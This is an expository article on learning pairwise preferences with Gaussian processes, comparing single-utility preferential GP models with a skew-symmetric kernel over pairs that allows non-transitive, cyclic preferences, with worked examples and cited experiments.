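# Learning non-transitive preferences with Gaussian processes, and whether preference models should assume transitivity

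## Comparisons, transitivity and Gaussian processes

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to predict which of two items a person will prefer. A model learns from comparisons people have already made, such as which of two films or two answers is better, and predicts comparisons nobody has made yet. Most classical models assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Real judgements sometimes break this rule, and researchers disagree about how a model should handle these violations.

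An admissions officer is choosing between three college applicants. The officer cares most about intellectual ability, but ignores gaps of five points or less and decides those cases on social skills. Anna scores 60 for ability and 80 for social skills, Ben 64 and 70, and Clara 68 and 60. The officer prefers Anna to Ben, because the four-point gap in ability is negligible and Anna has better social skills, and prefers Ben to Clara for the same reason. But Clara's ability score is eight points higher than Anna's, so the officer prefers Clara to Anna, and the three preferences form a cycle. These numbers are invented, but the psychologist Amos Tversky tested this rule in 1969 on people choosing between college applicants, in an experiment described by Davies (2007) in *Decision Behavior*.

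Cycles can arise in other ways too. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, imagine an item C whose description contains a detail that is relevant to comparing C with A but not to comparing C with B. When the detail is relevant, it changes the criterion the person uses.

If a model trained on the officer's choices gives each applicant a single score, it must get at least one of the three choices wrong. Without that restriction, it can predict all three correctly, but it has no best applicant to recommend.

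### Why researchers collect comparisons

The difficulty would disappear if the officer had given each applicant a mark out of ten. Numbers have an order, so preferences derived from one set of ratings can never form a cycle. Cycles enter the data only because researchers ask for comparisons, which they do for practical reasons. According to Chau and colleagues, explicit ratings are often scarce or expensive, people judge relative differences better than absolute quantities, and the scale is ambiguous without a reference point (one rater's 3 is another rater's 4).

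Subtracting two ratings gives a comparison, but the ratings can't be recovered from the comparison. This makes ratings more informative only if both kinds of answer are equally noisy. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether they are, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task they randomly assigned 100 workers to rate items or compare them, then converted the ratings into comparisons. Workers who compared the areas of circles directly were wrong 6% of the time, against 17% for comparisons derived from ratings. For the pitch of piano notes, the figures were 20% and 29%. Direct comparison was faster in all seven tasks and had the lower error in six. The exception was a task on advertising tag-lines, where direct comparison had an error of 44% against 42%. That task had no right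 answers, so "error" meant disagreement between workers.

Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by rating each and then subtracting. If so, this is a reason to collect comparisons, but also to doubt that they will always be transitive, because a person who doesn't consult stored scores has nothing to keep their answers consistent.

The advantage of comparisons over ratings depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. On average, two raters agreed on 95% of direct comparisons and 85% of the comparisons implied by their ratings, but most pairs in the comparison task were far apart in quality and so easy to judge. When the raters compared captions for the same image, which were closer in quality, agreement was 90%. Comparisons were only slightly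 faster, taking 9.45 seconds per question against 10.16 for ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) points out that ratings remain the default in most applications and are far more abundant. It proposes collecting both, which in some settings gives more accurate scores than either alone for the same budget.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training language models on relative orderings of their answers as common practice, with ratings often kept as supplementary data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mainly mathematical reason for using pairwise comparisons, which is that they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice.

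### Preference relations and utility

Write x ≻ y for "the person strictly prefers x to y", and x ⪰ y for "the person finds x at least as good as y". The definitions that matter here are these:

- **Asymmetry**: if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x.
- **Transitivity**: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.
- **Negative transitivity**: if not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z, then not x ≻ z.
- **Completeness**: for any x and y, either x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x, or both.

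Economists call a strict preference consistent, or rational, when it is asymmetric and negatively transitive. These two properties imply ordinary transitivity. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z but not x ≻ z. Since y ≻ z, asymmetry gives "not z ≻ y". Negative transitivity applied to "not x ≻ z" and "not z ≻ y" then gives "not x ≻ y", which contradicts the assumption that x ≻ y.

The converse fails. Suppose the officer prefers Anna with one extra prize to Anna without it, but cannot say whether a gifted violinist is better or worse than either version. These preferences are transitive but not negatively transitive, because the officer does not prefer Anna with the prize to the violinist, or the violinist to Anna without it, but does prefer Anna with the prize to Anna without it. Besides cycles, negative transitivity rules out this kind of incomparability, where neither item is better and they are not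 equal either. The same requirements are more familiar when stated in terms of ⪰. If x ⪰ y means "not y ≻ x", then ≻ is asymmetric exactly when ⪰ is complete, and ≻ is negatively transitive exactly when ⪰ is transitive.

A utility function u gives each item one number, and it represents a preference when x ≻ y holds if and only if u(x) > u(y). *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) states the economist David Kreps's form of the theorem that, on a finite set of items, a strict preference has a utility if and only if it is asymmetric and negatively transitive. One such utility sets u(x) to the number of items that x beats. If x ≻ y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so u(x) is larger than u(y). If x does not beat y, then by negative transitivity y beats everything x beats, so u(x) is no larger than u(y). In the officer's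 cycle, each applicant beats exactly one other, so this count gives all three the same utility. No other assignment can represent the cycle either, because it would have to satisfy u(Anna) > u(Ben) > u(Clara) > u(Anna), which is impossible.

The theorem also holds for countable sets, meaning those whose members can be put in a list, but uncountable sets need an extra condition. This matters because items often have continuous features such as price or temperature. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives a standard example of how the theorem can fail without the condition. Each item is a pair (r, i), where r is any real number and i is 1 or 2, and a person prefers the larger r, using i only to break ties. This preference is complete and transitive. A utility u for it would need a gap between u(r, 1) and u(r, 2) for every r, and no two gaps could overlap. Each gap would contain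 a different fraction, but there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many fractions, so no such utility exists.

A complete, transitive preference has a utility if and only if it is also separable, meaning that there is a countable set Z of items such that whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ⪰ z ⪰ y. The economist Gerard Debreu gave a more intuitive sufficient condition in the 1950s. If the items form a separable metric space, such as ordinary space of any finite dimension, and the preference is continuous, meaning that if x beats y, it still does after any small enough change to either, then a continuous utility exists.

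These theorems determine only the order of the numbers u assigns. Replacing u with its cube, or with any other strictly increasing function of u, leaves the ranking unchanged. A statement such as "x beats y by twice as much as y beats z" therefore has no meaning until something else gives meaning to the differences.

### From preferences to probabilities

Noise supplies it. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and different people disagree. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) puts this down to subjective criteria, to the different weights that people place on them, and to the difficulty of perceiving small differences. Preference models therefore predict a probability of choice, and they do so through a preference function g(x, y): a number that is positive when the person prefers x to y, negative when the person prefers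 y to x, and larger when the preference is stronger. The probability is

p(x preferred to y) = σ(g(x, y)),

where σ is an increasing function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½ and σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1.

If ties are not allowed, the probabilities that x wins and that y wins must add up to one. This requires g(x, y) = −g(y, x), a property called skew-symmetry. Swapping the two items reverses the preference but doesn't change its strength.

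The two most common choices of σ are the logistic and probit forms. The logistic form is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns g = 1 into a probability of 73% and g = 2 into 88%. The probit form is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives 84% and 98% for the same values. Both forms can be derived by assuming that a person has a utility f, adds a new random error to each item's utility at every comparison, and picks the item with the higher total. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, errors from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) lead to the logistic form and Gaussian errors lead to the probit form. With g(x, y) = f(x) − f(y), the logistic version is the Bradley–Terry model and the probit version is Thurstone's model of 1927. Both forms give a probability of 50% at g = 0, so the choice of σ doesn't affect whether preferences can be cyclic.

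What does have a bearing is the form of g. Preferences are rankable when g(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) for some utility f, and there is a simple test for this. Around any three items the differences cancel:

g(x, y) + g(y, z) + g(z, x) = 0.

A skew-symmetric g that passes this test on every triple is rankable. A cycle in which each applicant beats the next with g = 1 fails, because the sum is 3. A transitive pattern can also fail. If Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Clara and Anna beats Clara, all with g = 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if Anna beats Ben 73% of the time and Ben beats Clara 73% of the time, Anna must beat Clara 88% of the time, but in this pattern she does so only 73% of the time. Rankability is therefore a stronger assumption than transitivity, and a model that drops it may fit better even on data without cycles.

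A cycle in the data can arise by chance even when g is not cyclic. If three items have equal utility and a person judges each pair once, every answer is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A model has to learn the unknown function, f or g, from a limited number of comparisons. A Gaussian process (GP) starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it as data arrive. By definition, the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A GP is fully specified by a mean, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. If the covariance is high, the model treats the two items as similar, so data about one also affect its predictions about the other. A kernel must be positive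 definite so that no weighted sum of the function's values has a negative variance.

Benavoli and Azzimonti use room temperature as their running example, and it suits a small calculation. Let f(x) be someone's utility for a room at x degrees Celsius, and take a common kernel, the squared exponential:

k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²)).

The lengthscale ℓ, here 2 degrees, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Before any data, the utility at every temperature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we then measure the utility at 20 degrees as 1, with noise variance 0.25, the updated mean at x is k(x, 20)/1.25 and the updated variance is 1 − k(x, 20)²/1.25.

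| Temperature | Covariance with 20 °C | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 20 °C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 25 °C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The estimate at 20 degrees moves most of the way to the measurement. The estimate at 18 degrees moves part of the way and becomes somewhat more certain. The estimate at 25 degrees barely changes, and its standard deviation still shows how uncertain it is, which is useful for deciding which question to ask next.

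A comparison shows only which option won, for example that 20 degrees beat 25, and not a measured value like the 1 above. A logistic or probit likelihood therefore replaces the Gaussian noise. The updated distribution is then no longer Gaussian and must be approximated or sampled, but the kernel still spreads information between similar items.

Every kernel also determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of all finite weighted sums of the functions k(·, x₁), k(·, x₂) and so on, together with the limits of such sums. In this space, the inner product of a function with k(·, x) is the function's value at x. The inner product also gives each function a norm, which for a kernel like the one above is larger for functions that wiggle more. The new mean in the table is 0.8 times k(·, 20), so it belongs to this space. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues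 (2025) study the many equivalences between GP and RKHS methods in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. Because of these links, questions about what a GP model can learn often become questions about which functions its kernel's space contains or comes close to.

The most important decision in modelling preferences with a GP is which function to put it on. The preferential Gaussian process (PGP), proposed by Chu and Ghahramani in 2005, builds in transitivity by putting the GP on a single utility f, and it attributes any cycle to noise. The generalised preferential Gaussian process (GPGP) of Chau and colleagues does not assume transitivity. It puts the GP directly on skew-symmetric functions g of two items, so it can learn a cycle as readily as a ranking. Another approach explains cycles with several utilities. The admissions officer, for example, would have one utility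 for ability and another for social skills, and the conflict between them would produce the cycle.

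## One utility plus noise: the view that transitivity should be built in

The admissions officer may have a utility even though the three choices form a cycle. The officer may find the three applicants about equally good and answer almost at random when a choice is close. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, built this explanation into the PGP. Chau and colleagues reject the assumption of a single utility, which they find in many later models, including ones for recommender systems, crowd preferences and reinforcement learning.

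### From comparisons to a utility

The PGP starts from a GP with mean zero on f, whose kernel is called the base kernel. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each answer for a given f. In a world without noise, x would beat y with probability 1 if f(x) ≥ f(y) and with probability 0 otherwise. That version breaks down on the officer's data. Only a three-way tie fits the cycle, and the prior gives exact ties probability zero, so Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero. Chu and Ghahramani therefore add an independent Gaussian error with variance σ² to each of the two utilities. The difference between the errors has variance 2σ², which gives

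p(x preferred to y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the probit form and σ sets the noise level. Multiplying the prior by one such factor for every comparison, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the updated distribution of f, called the posterior.

Suppose that in the room temperature example, with the same base kernel and error variance of 0.25, the person reports only that 20 degrees is better than 25. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, derives the exact mean and variance after one comparison. Let κ(x) = k(x, 20) − k(x, 25), and let r² be the prior variance of the noisy difference between the two utilities, here 1.91 + 0.50 = 2.41. The new mean at x is 0.80 κ(x)/r, and the new variance is 1 − 0.64 κ(x)²/r². The table compares these results with those from measuring the utility at 20 degrees as 1.

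| Temperature | Mean after the measurement | Standard deviation | Mean after "20 beats 25" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 20 °C | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 22.5 °C | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 °C | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.49 | 0.87 |

The comparison raises the estimate at 20 degrees and lowers it at 25 by the same amount. It also raises the estimate at 18 degrees, which is close to 20, and leaves the estimate at 22.5, halfway between 20 and 25, unchanged. The comparison reduces the standard deviations much less than the measurement does. If someone asked the same question again, the model would give 20 degrees a 79% chance of winning.

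### Approximate and exact inference

The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so its mean and variance do not describe it completely. Learning that 20 beats 25 nearly rules out utilities that make 25 far better, but it hardly separates a moderate advantage for 20 from a huge one. This shrinks one side of the bell curve much more than the other.

Chu and Ghahramani handle this with Laplace's approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its highest point. To find that point they minimise

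S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(z) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z is the winner's utility minus the loser's, divided by √2 σ, and K is the matrix of prior covariances. The first term penalises disagreement with the answers, and the second penalises utilities that the prior makes improbable. The function is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a minimum that is only local. The curvature of S at the minimum then determines the spread of the Gaussian. For two new items r and s with estimated utilities μ(r) and μ(s), the prediction is

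p(r preferred to s) = Φ((μ(r) − μ(s)) / σ*),

where σ*² is 2σ² plus the remaining variance of f(r) − f(s). A large gap between the estimates therefore produces a confident prediction only if the model is also fairly certain of the gap.

If the officer's cycle is the only data, setting all three utilities to zero minimises both terms of S. The model then predicts 50% for every pair with any base kernel, even if the officer repeats the same three answers a hundred times.

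The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, but hardly at all with the number of comparisons. This matters because 100 items can form 4,950 pairs. In tests on five datasets, Chu and Ghahramani's method had lower error rates than a support vector machine (an older kernel method that turns each comparison into two training examples), significantly so on three of them in the statistical sense. On a dataset about computer processors, for instance, the error was 12.1% against 15.3%. However, they had generated the comparisons from numerical targets such as house prices, so a utility existed by construction and the tests could not have exposed a failure of transitivity.

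Fifteen years later, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) proved that the probit posterior is exactly a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the GP with extra parameters for asymmetry. At any finite set of items, its density is a Gaussian density multiplied by a multivariate version of Φ and divided by a constant. A sample from it is the sum of a Gaussian vector and a second Gaussian vector that has been truncated at a threshold in each component and then transformed, and both can be drawn efficiently.

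Comparison with the exact form showed how rough Laplace's approximation can be. Benavoli and colleagues generated seven comparisons from a known function of one variable and fitted the exact and Laplace versions with identical settings. At one of the points they examined, the approximation heavily underestimated the mean. They then used both versions to search for the best item on six standard test functions, choosing which pair to compare next, with 20 runs of 100 comparisons each. The exact version did better on all six, whichever rule chose the pairs, and needed less computing time. A companion paper, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020), extended the result to data that mix comparisons with numerical measurements or yes-or-no labels. The logistic form has no such closed-form posterior.

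Ryzhov's method is approximate but needs much less computation when comparisons arrive one at a time. After each comparison, it replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, then uses that Gaussian as the prior for the next comparison. Errors might build up, since every step starts from an approximation. Ryzhov controls them by sometimes comparing two items that lie closer together than the pair first proposed, and proves that the estimates converge on the true utility's essential structure. Ryzhov also gives the first convergence rates for a method of this kind. With one common choice of kernel, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed shortfall from the best item shrinks as n^(−1/4) after n comparisons, compared with n^(−3/8) for direct measurements. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about six times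 as many direct measurements.

All of this work improves the estimate of f but still assumes that f exists. Rewriting the model in terms of pairs shows the effect of that assumption most clearly.

### The preference kernel

The likelihood depends on f only through the difference f(x) − f(y). Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, therefore drop f and work with the preference function g(x, y) = f(x) − f(y). Differences of jointly Gaussian variables are themselves jointly Gaussian, so a GP on f implies a GP on g. Its kernel is the covariance between two differences, which expands into four terms:

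cov(g(w, x), g(y, z)) = cov(f(w) − f(x), f(y) − f(z))

= k(w, y) + k(x, z) − k(w, z) − k(x, y).

Houlsby and colleagues call this the preference kernel. Two comparisons have a high covariance when their first items are alike and their second items are alike. The covariance is negative when the first item of each resembles the second item of the other.

With this kernel, preference learning becomes binary classification. The input is a pair of items and the label is which one won, so any existing software for GP classification can fit the model. Houlsby and colleagues used this simplification to model many people at once, writing each person's g as a weighted sum of a few shared functions. Every shared function is a difference of utilities, so every weighted sum is too, and each person still has a utility even though people can differ.

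We can apply the kernel to Anna, Ben and Clara using the simplest base kernel, where k(x, x') is 1 if x and x' are the same applicant and 0 otherwise. The variance of g(A, B) is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. The covariance between g(A, B) and g(B, C) is k(A, B) + k(B, C) − k(A, C) − k(B, B) = 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. The other entries follow in the same way.

| | g(A, B) | g(B, C) | g(C, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(A, B) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
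| g(B, C) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| g(C, A) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The variance of the sum g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) is the total of all nine entries in the covariance matrix, which is 3 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 0. The sum also has mean zero, so it is always zero. In a cycle, all three terms would have the same sign and could not add up to zero. A cyclic g therefore has prior probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability is also zero, however many cyclic answers the officer gives.

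The three differences cancel with any base kernel, not only the simple one used here. Benavoli and Azzimonti express the same fact through the covariance matrix for three pairs, which has rank two because any two of the differences determine the third. The generalised kernel of Chau and colleagues removes this restriction by multiplying base kernels where the kernel discussed here adds them.

### A stronger assumption than transitivity

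The test for rankability is equivalent to g(x, z) = g(x, y) + g(y, z), a property called additivity. Additivity rules out cycles and also limits the strengths of preferences, so it restricts the choice probabilities.

There are several ways to state transitivity for probabilities. Write p(x, y) for the probability that a person prefers x to y, and suppose that p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least ½. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives three conditions on p(x, z):

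- **Weak stochastic transitivity**: p(x, z) is at least ½.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity**: p(x, z) is at least the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z).
- **Strong stochastic transitivity**: p(x, z) is at least the larger of the two.

Any model with a single utility satisfies the strong condition, whichever increasing function σ turns utility differences into probabilities. If f(x) ≥ f(y) ≥ f(z), the gap between x and z is at least as wide as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so the probability of preferring x to z is at least as high as the other two probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model also fixes its exact value, which is 0.88 when the other two are both 0.73. The table shows which conditions some other patterns satisfy.

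| p(A, B), p(B, C), p(A, C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.80 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.27 | no | no | no | no |

Only the last pattern is a cycle. The one above it, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, has a clear order, with A first and C last, but no utility can reproduce it. With equal and unlimited data on all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives 0.61, 0.61 and 0.72, an error of about 12 percentage points on every pair. The model still gets the order right, which is enough here for someone who needs only a ranking, but it would mislead anyone who needs to know how strong or how widespread a preference is.

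These restrictions hold for each utility separately. The PGP's predictions average over the utilities that are plausible given the data. Such averages can depart from additivity, and even from strong stochastic transitivity, because the data determine some utility gaps more precisely than others. The departures come from missing data and fade as comparisons accumulate.

Strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that a utility fits, either. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, numbered 1 to 4, with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. A buyer always chooses the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Suppose the buyer prefers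 car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8. The buyer always prefers car 2 to car 4, because their fuel economies differ by 12 kilometres per litre.

Under a single utility, the first two figures mean that f(1) − f(2) is larger than f(3) − f(4). Rearranging gives f(1) − f(3) > f(2) − f(4), so the buyer should prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 to car 4. But the buyer prefers car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 with probability 1. Like the admissions officer, the buyer lets one criterion decide large gaps and another decide small ones. The buyer's criteria agree on the order of the cars, so they don't produce a cycle as the officer's conflicting criteria do, but the single-utility model still fails. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of items from four up, some strongly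 transitive patterns are at least a fixed distance from every model of this type, whatever σ it uses.

They also cite several experiments in which people's choices did not fit such models. In one from 1997, Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every specific form of σ they tested, but usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity. Such results count against additivity but provide little evidence about cycles.

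One reason to accept such a strong assumption is that it lets a model learn more from a small amount of data. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the common models in a nested order, from most to least restrictive: the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, utilities with any σ, strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity, and finally no restriction. Shah and colleagues asked how accurately a statistician could estimate all the probabilities from one comparison of each pair. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best achievable error shrinks at almost the same rate as under a specific utility model. Under the weak or moderate condition, the worst-case error is nearly as bad as with no assumption. Ruling out cycles is therefore of little statistical use without additional structure.

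*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) makes a related argument. If every pair has its own free probability, the best estimate for a pair is the fraction of its contests that each item has won, and there is no basis for predicting a pair that nobody has compared. This is a good argument for building in some structure, but a weaker one for building in a utility. Both results are for items without features, but a GP can use features to predict a new pair from similar pairs it has seen, even without assuming transitivity.

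### Modelling the causes of inconsistent answers

Benavoli and Azzimonti give the most developed case for keeping the utility. Since nobody knows in advance whether a person's preferences are transitive, they ask why we shouldn't always use the model with the fewest assumptions. They answer that modelling the causes of apparent irrationality is more insightful and more accurate than assuming the person is simply irrational. This argument is about prediction and understanding, and holds whether or not cyclic preferences would harm the person who has them. They illustrate it with an imaginary person, Alice, whose utility for room temperature has three peaks, one each for exercise, work and relaxation.

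One cause is limited discernment. In the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1956 model, Alice prefers x to y only if f(x) > f(y) + δ, where δ is the just noticeable difference. If neither utility exceeds the other by more than δ, she says she cannot tell the options apart. Her strict preferences remain transitive, but "cannot tell apart" is not, because many unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one. Benavoli and Azzimonti treat these answers as data, because each shows that two utilities lie within δ of each other. In their example, two of the 19 pairs were too close for Alice to separate. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20 degrees to 18, and a high probability that she could not distinguish 13 from 18.

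Alice sometimes makes mistakes when she has to choose between options she can't tell apart. The probit likelihood models this by making errors more likely as the utilities get closer. Benavoli and Azzimonti generated 19 answers, including two errors, and the model did not clearly favour either 20 or 18 degrees. With 40 answers, it gave the correct preference a probability close to one, and it also performed well with four times as much noise. As the noise approaches zero, this likelihood turns into the noise-free one, so the same model also suits a person who never errs.

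A subtler cause is noise that belongs to an item rather than to a single answer. If a draught makes 19 degrees feel worse than it should, it affects every comparison involving 19 degrees. The usual likelihood treats these answers as independent, although they share one error. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew one error for each of 16 temperatures and generated 80 comparisons. The model with independent errors fitted the noise as if it were part of the utility and was far too confident. A model that gave each temperature its own persistent error did much better.

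These models make a PGP more realistic, but they explain only some cycles. Luce's threshold can't produce a cycle of strict preferences. If the officer judged by ability alone, they would prefer Clara to Anna and notice no difference in the other two pairs. The cycle appears only because the officer then turns to social skills. Persistent errors can't produce a cycle in Alice's example either, because the true utility plus the error is a fixed number for each temperature, and her answers follow the order of those numbers. Only independent errors create cycles, and they do so by chance. If a person repeatedly gives the same cyclic answers, a defender of utilities needs another explanation. Benavoli and Azzimonti's is that several utilities are in conflict.

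### The temperature and humidity test

Benavoli and Azzimonti also tested what a model gains from assuming a utility. They gave Alice a utility with three separate peaks over combinations of temperature and humidity. The 14 temperatures and seven humidity levels made 98 combinations and 4,753 possible pairs. Each model learned from 130 pairs, less than 3% of the total, and predicted Alice's choice in 60 others. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with new random pairs.

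They compared the PGP in its classification form, a GP with the preference kernel, against two ordinary classifiers: a GP with a squared exponential kernel on the combined features of both items, and a neural network with two layers of five neurons. Neither ordinary classifier had skew-symmetry built in, so they trained both on every pair in both orders and averaged the two predictions. Chau and colleagues describe this workaround as theoretically questionable.

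| | PGP | GP classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Implied preferences predicted correctly | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The second row comes from a separate check, in which the researchers put "x beats y" and "y beats z" in the training data and tested whether each model predicted that x beats z. The PGP always did. The classifiers don't assume transitivity but usually made the same prediction, so they had learned most of it from the data. In a statistical test that ignored differences in accuracy below one percentage point, the PGP was better than the GP classifier with a probability of practically 1.

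The PGP's nine-point advantage from only 130 comparisons is large and supports the argument that structure helps when data are scarce. But Alice's answers came from a true utility, so the PGP's central assumption was correct by design, and the experiment can't show what happens when real people violate it. The experiment also didn't compare the PGP with the GPGP, which guarantees skew-symmetry through its kernel and leaves out only transitivity. Some of the nine points may therefore come from skew-symmetry rather than from assuming a utility.

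## A Gaussian process over pairs of items: the view that transitivity should be left out

If one of two items must win, preferences are skew-symmetric but not necessarily transitive. The GPGP therefore guarantees skew-symmetry without assigning each item a utility. Its kernel comes from an earlier paper, *From ranking to intransitive preference learning*, where Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues (2009) designed it for problems in which, they argue, violations of transitivity are not noise.

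### Cycles without mistakes

Their opening example is a betting company that wants to predict tennis matches. A player's chances depend on the opponent as well as general skill, so A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. More matches would confirm such a cycle.

Three dice can form a cycle. Suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Then A rolls higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, each with probability 5/9. The cycle is a fixed property of the dice, even though each roll is random. Pahikkala and colleagues also cite reports of cycles in competition between bacteria and between fungi, in the mating of lizards and in the food choices of birds.

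Such cycles can arise when different features decide different comparisons. Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011), in *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data*, use an ecological model in which each species has a score on several limiting factors, such as its resistance to disease. The probability that one species dominates another is the share of factors on which it scores higher. Here is a small case with invented scores:

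| | Light | Minerals | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Species 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Species 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Species 1 beats species 2 on light and minerals, species 2 beats species 3 on light and disease, and species 3 beats species 1 on minerals and disease. Each therefore dominates the next with probability 2/3. This cycle arises even though each factor ranks the species consistently and no one has made an error.

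Chau and colleagues extend the argument to people. In their example, a detail matters when someone compares C with A but not when they compare C with B. They believe that in many cases inconsistent preferences are fundamental to the process that generates the data. They point to a 2015 study by Zoghi and colleagues, who compared ranking functions for search engines in pairs. Cases without a Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other more than half the time) far outnumbered cases with one. If a single utility with a unique maximum had governed the comparisons, the item at that maximum would have been a Condorcet winner. The study is only indirect evidence about one person's preferences, because a ranking function's wins and losses add up over many searches.

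Pahikkala and colleagues accept that the motivation for allowing cycles is debatable in traditional decision theory, but find it more convincing for games and biology. Waegeman and colleagues concede that most applications involve fairly strong transitivity, and that one can argue for it when people decide rationally after careful comparison. The case for the GPGP therefore holds even if cycles are uncommon, as long as a modeller can't rule them out in advance and allowing for them does little harm.

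A model can still be useful without an overall ranking. *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an online game in which the results run in cycles. Nobody can rank these players by skill, but the model can still list any player x's opponents from hardest to easiest by ordering each opponent y by g(x, y).

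### Building the kernel

A kernel for pairs measures how similar two comparisons are. To build one, Pahikkala and colleagues start from the features of single items. Any base kernel can be written as an inner product k(x, x') = φ(x) · φ(x'), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing x, possibly an infinitely long one. They describe an ordered pair (u, u') by multiplying every feature of u by every feature of u'. The resulting list is the Kronecker product φ(u) ⊗ φ(u'), and the inner product of two such lists is a product of base kernels:

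(φ(u) ⊗ φ(u')) · (φ(v) ⊗ φ(v')) = k(u, v) k(u', v').

These features can express any kind of relation, including ones like "u trusts u'" that are not skew-symmetric. To get a preference, Pahikkala and colleagues subtract the features of the reversed pair, which leaves

φ(u) ⊗ φ(u') − φ(u') ⊗ φ(u).

Swapping u and u' now changes the sign of every feature, and therefore of every weighted sum of features. The inner product of two such lists has four terms, and these form two equal pairs:

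2 [k(u, v) k(u', v') − k(u, v') k(u', v)].

The factor in front only rescales the strength of preferences. Chau and colleagues leave it out, which gives the generalised preferential kernel:

cov(g(u, u'), g(v, v')) = k(u, v) k(u', v') − k(u, v') k(u', v).

The same construction produces the PGP. If the list for a pair contains only the features of its first item, subtracting the list for the reversed pair leaves φ(u) − φ(u'), and the inner product of two such differences is the preference kernel of Houlsby and colleagues.

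The formula implies that g is skew-symmetric. Swapping u and u' exchanges the two products, which reverses the sign. If g(u, u') has variance V, then g(u', u) also has variance V, and their covariance is −V. The variance of their sum is V + V − 2V = 0, so g(u, u') + g(u', u) is always zero.

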